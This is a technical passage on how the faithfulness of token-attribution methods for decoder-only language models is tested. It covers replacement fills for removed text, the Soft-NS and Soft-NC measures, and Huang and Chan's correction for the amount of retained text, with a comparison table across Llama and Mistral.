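Decoder-only models such as Llama learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones, usually without mask tokens. Researchers have not agreed on what should replace removed text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question words with the padding token, which normally fills unused space after a short text. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences with tokens that mark the end of a text. Sridhar and colleagues put a placeholder word into exam questions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the replacement and should be compared only when the replacement is the same.

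*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a stricter rule in its definition of faithfulness: a test is valid only if the model's training covered the alterations the test makes. This rule would exclude most of these fills, and few people outside the companies that train large models could satisfy it.

Large language models also respond to missing text in ways that image classifiers cannot. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model may refuse to answer an unnatural prompt, or change its answer because a comma is missing. A model may also ignore the prompt and answer from memory, for example by still naming a sentiment when no words that express one remain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives answering from memory as the reason why all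 the methods it tested on generated biographies had limited comprehensiveness.

If a model answers from memory, its answer doesn't depend on the removed text, so the test correctly shows no effect. A refusal is closer to missingness bias, because the strange form of the prompt may have caused it.

### Holding the amount of retained text constant

Even with the same fill, a comparison is unfair if one method's explanations remove more text than another's. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) faced this problem in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer spans. The top-ranked span covers more words than the top-ranked token, so they removed the same number of tokens for each type.

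The problem is harder to see in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two measures for language models that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. These measures remove words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution scores, which range from 0 to 1. Soft-NS, the sufficiency test, keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80 per cent of the draws and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness test, removes the word in 80 per cent of the draws instead. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an alteration, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

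$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

A higher result is better in both tests. A method with larger attribution scores keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, so it can do better in both without ranking the words any better.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random attributions kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, kept 8. Their Soft-NS scores followed the same order, at 0.132, 0.089 and 0.032. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher than random attributions, with 0.138 and 62 words kept.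 *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) still uses the uncorrected measures, alongside several others.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose method A scores four words 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and method B scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the test keeps 1.64 words on average with A's scores and 2.4 with B's. With a target of 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which makes the two sets of scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging 15 random draws for each, and compute the area under the curve.

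They compared eight methods and random scores on five datasets, using Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Two of the methods are new here: DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline, and ReAGent replaces words with RoBERTa's suggestions. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention weights. The average areas were:

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
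|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
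| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Random scores now rank last on sufficiency for both models, which is good evidence that the correction works. But on comprehensiveness, they still rank above three methods for Llama and two for Mistral.

Grad-ELLM's lead on comprehensiveness is weak evidence that it is the best method. On Llama, the lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is about 0.55, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also set the number of network layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, based on how well the method did on these same measures.

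On BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's comprehensiveness was 2.398, so removing part of the text changed Llama's output more than twice as much as removing all of it, which lost information alone can hardly explain. The correction controls how many words remain, but it still replaces the others with zeros, one of the fills that BERT handled poorly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Keeping the same number of words also doesn't keep the same amount of information, since a word like "not" may decide a review, unlike "the".

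The methods beat random scores mainly when the target was above 0.5. In the sufficiency test, this means that at least half of the words remained. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the models need that much context or the methods misorder the most important words. A third possibility is the early breakdown seen with images, which makes all rankings look alike.

A transformer normally recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, so zeros in one place can change how it uses the remaining words. To separate this effect from others, Huang and Chan ran an additional experiment that repeated the tests with the attention weights from the intact text. Seven of the eight methods then beat random scores on comprehensiveness for each model, up from five. Some of the random scores' earlier success therefore probably came from changes in the models' attention weights when text was damaged, although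 most of the margins on Mistral were small.
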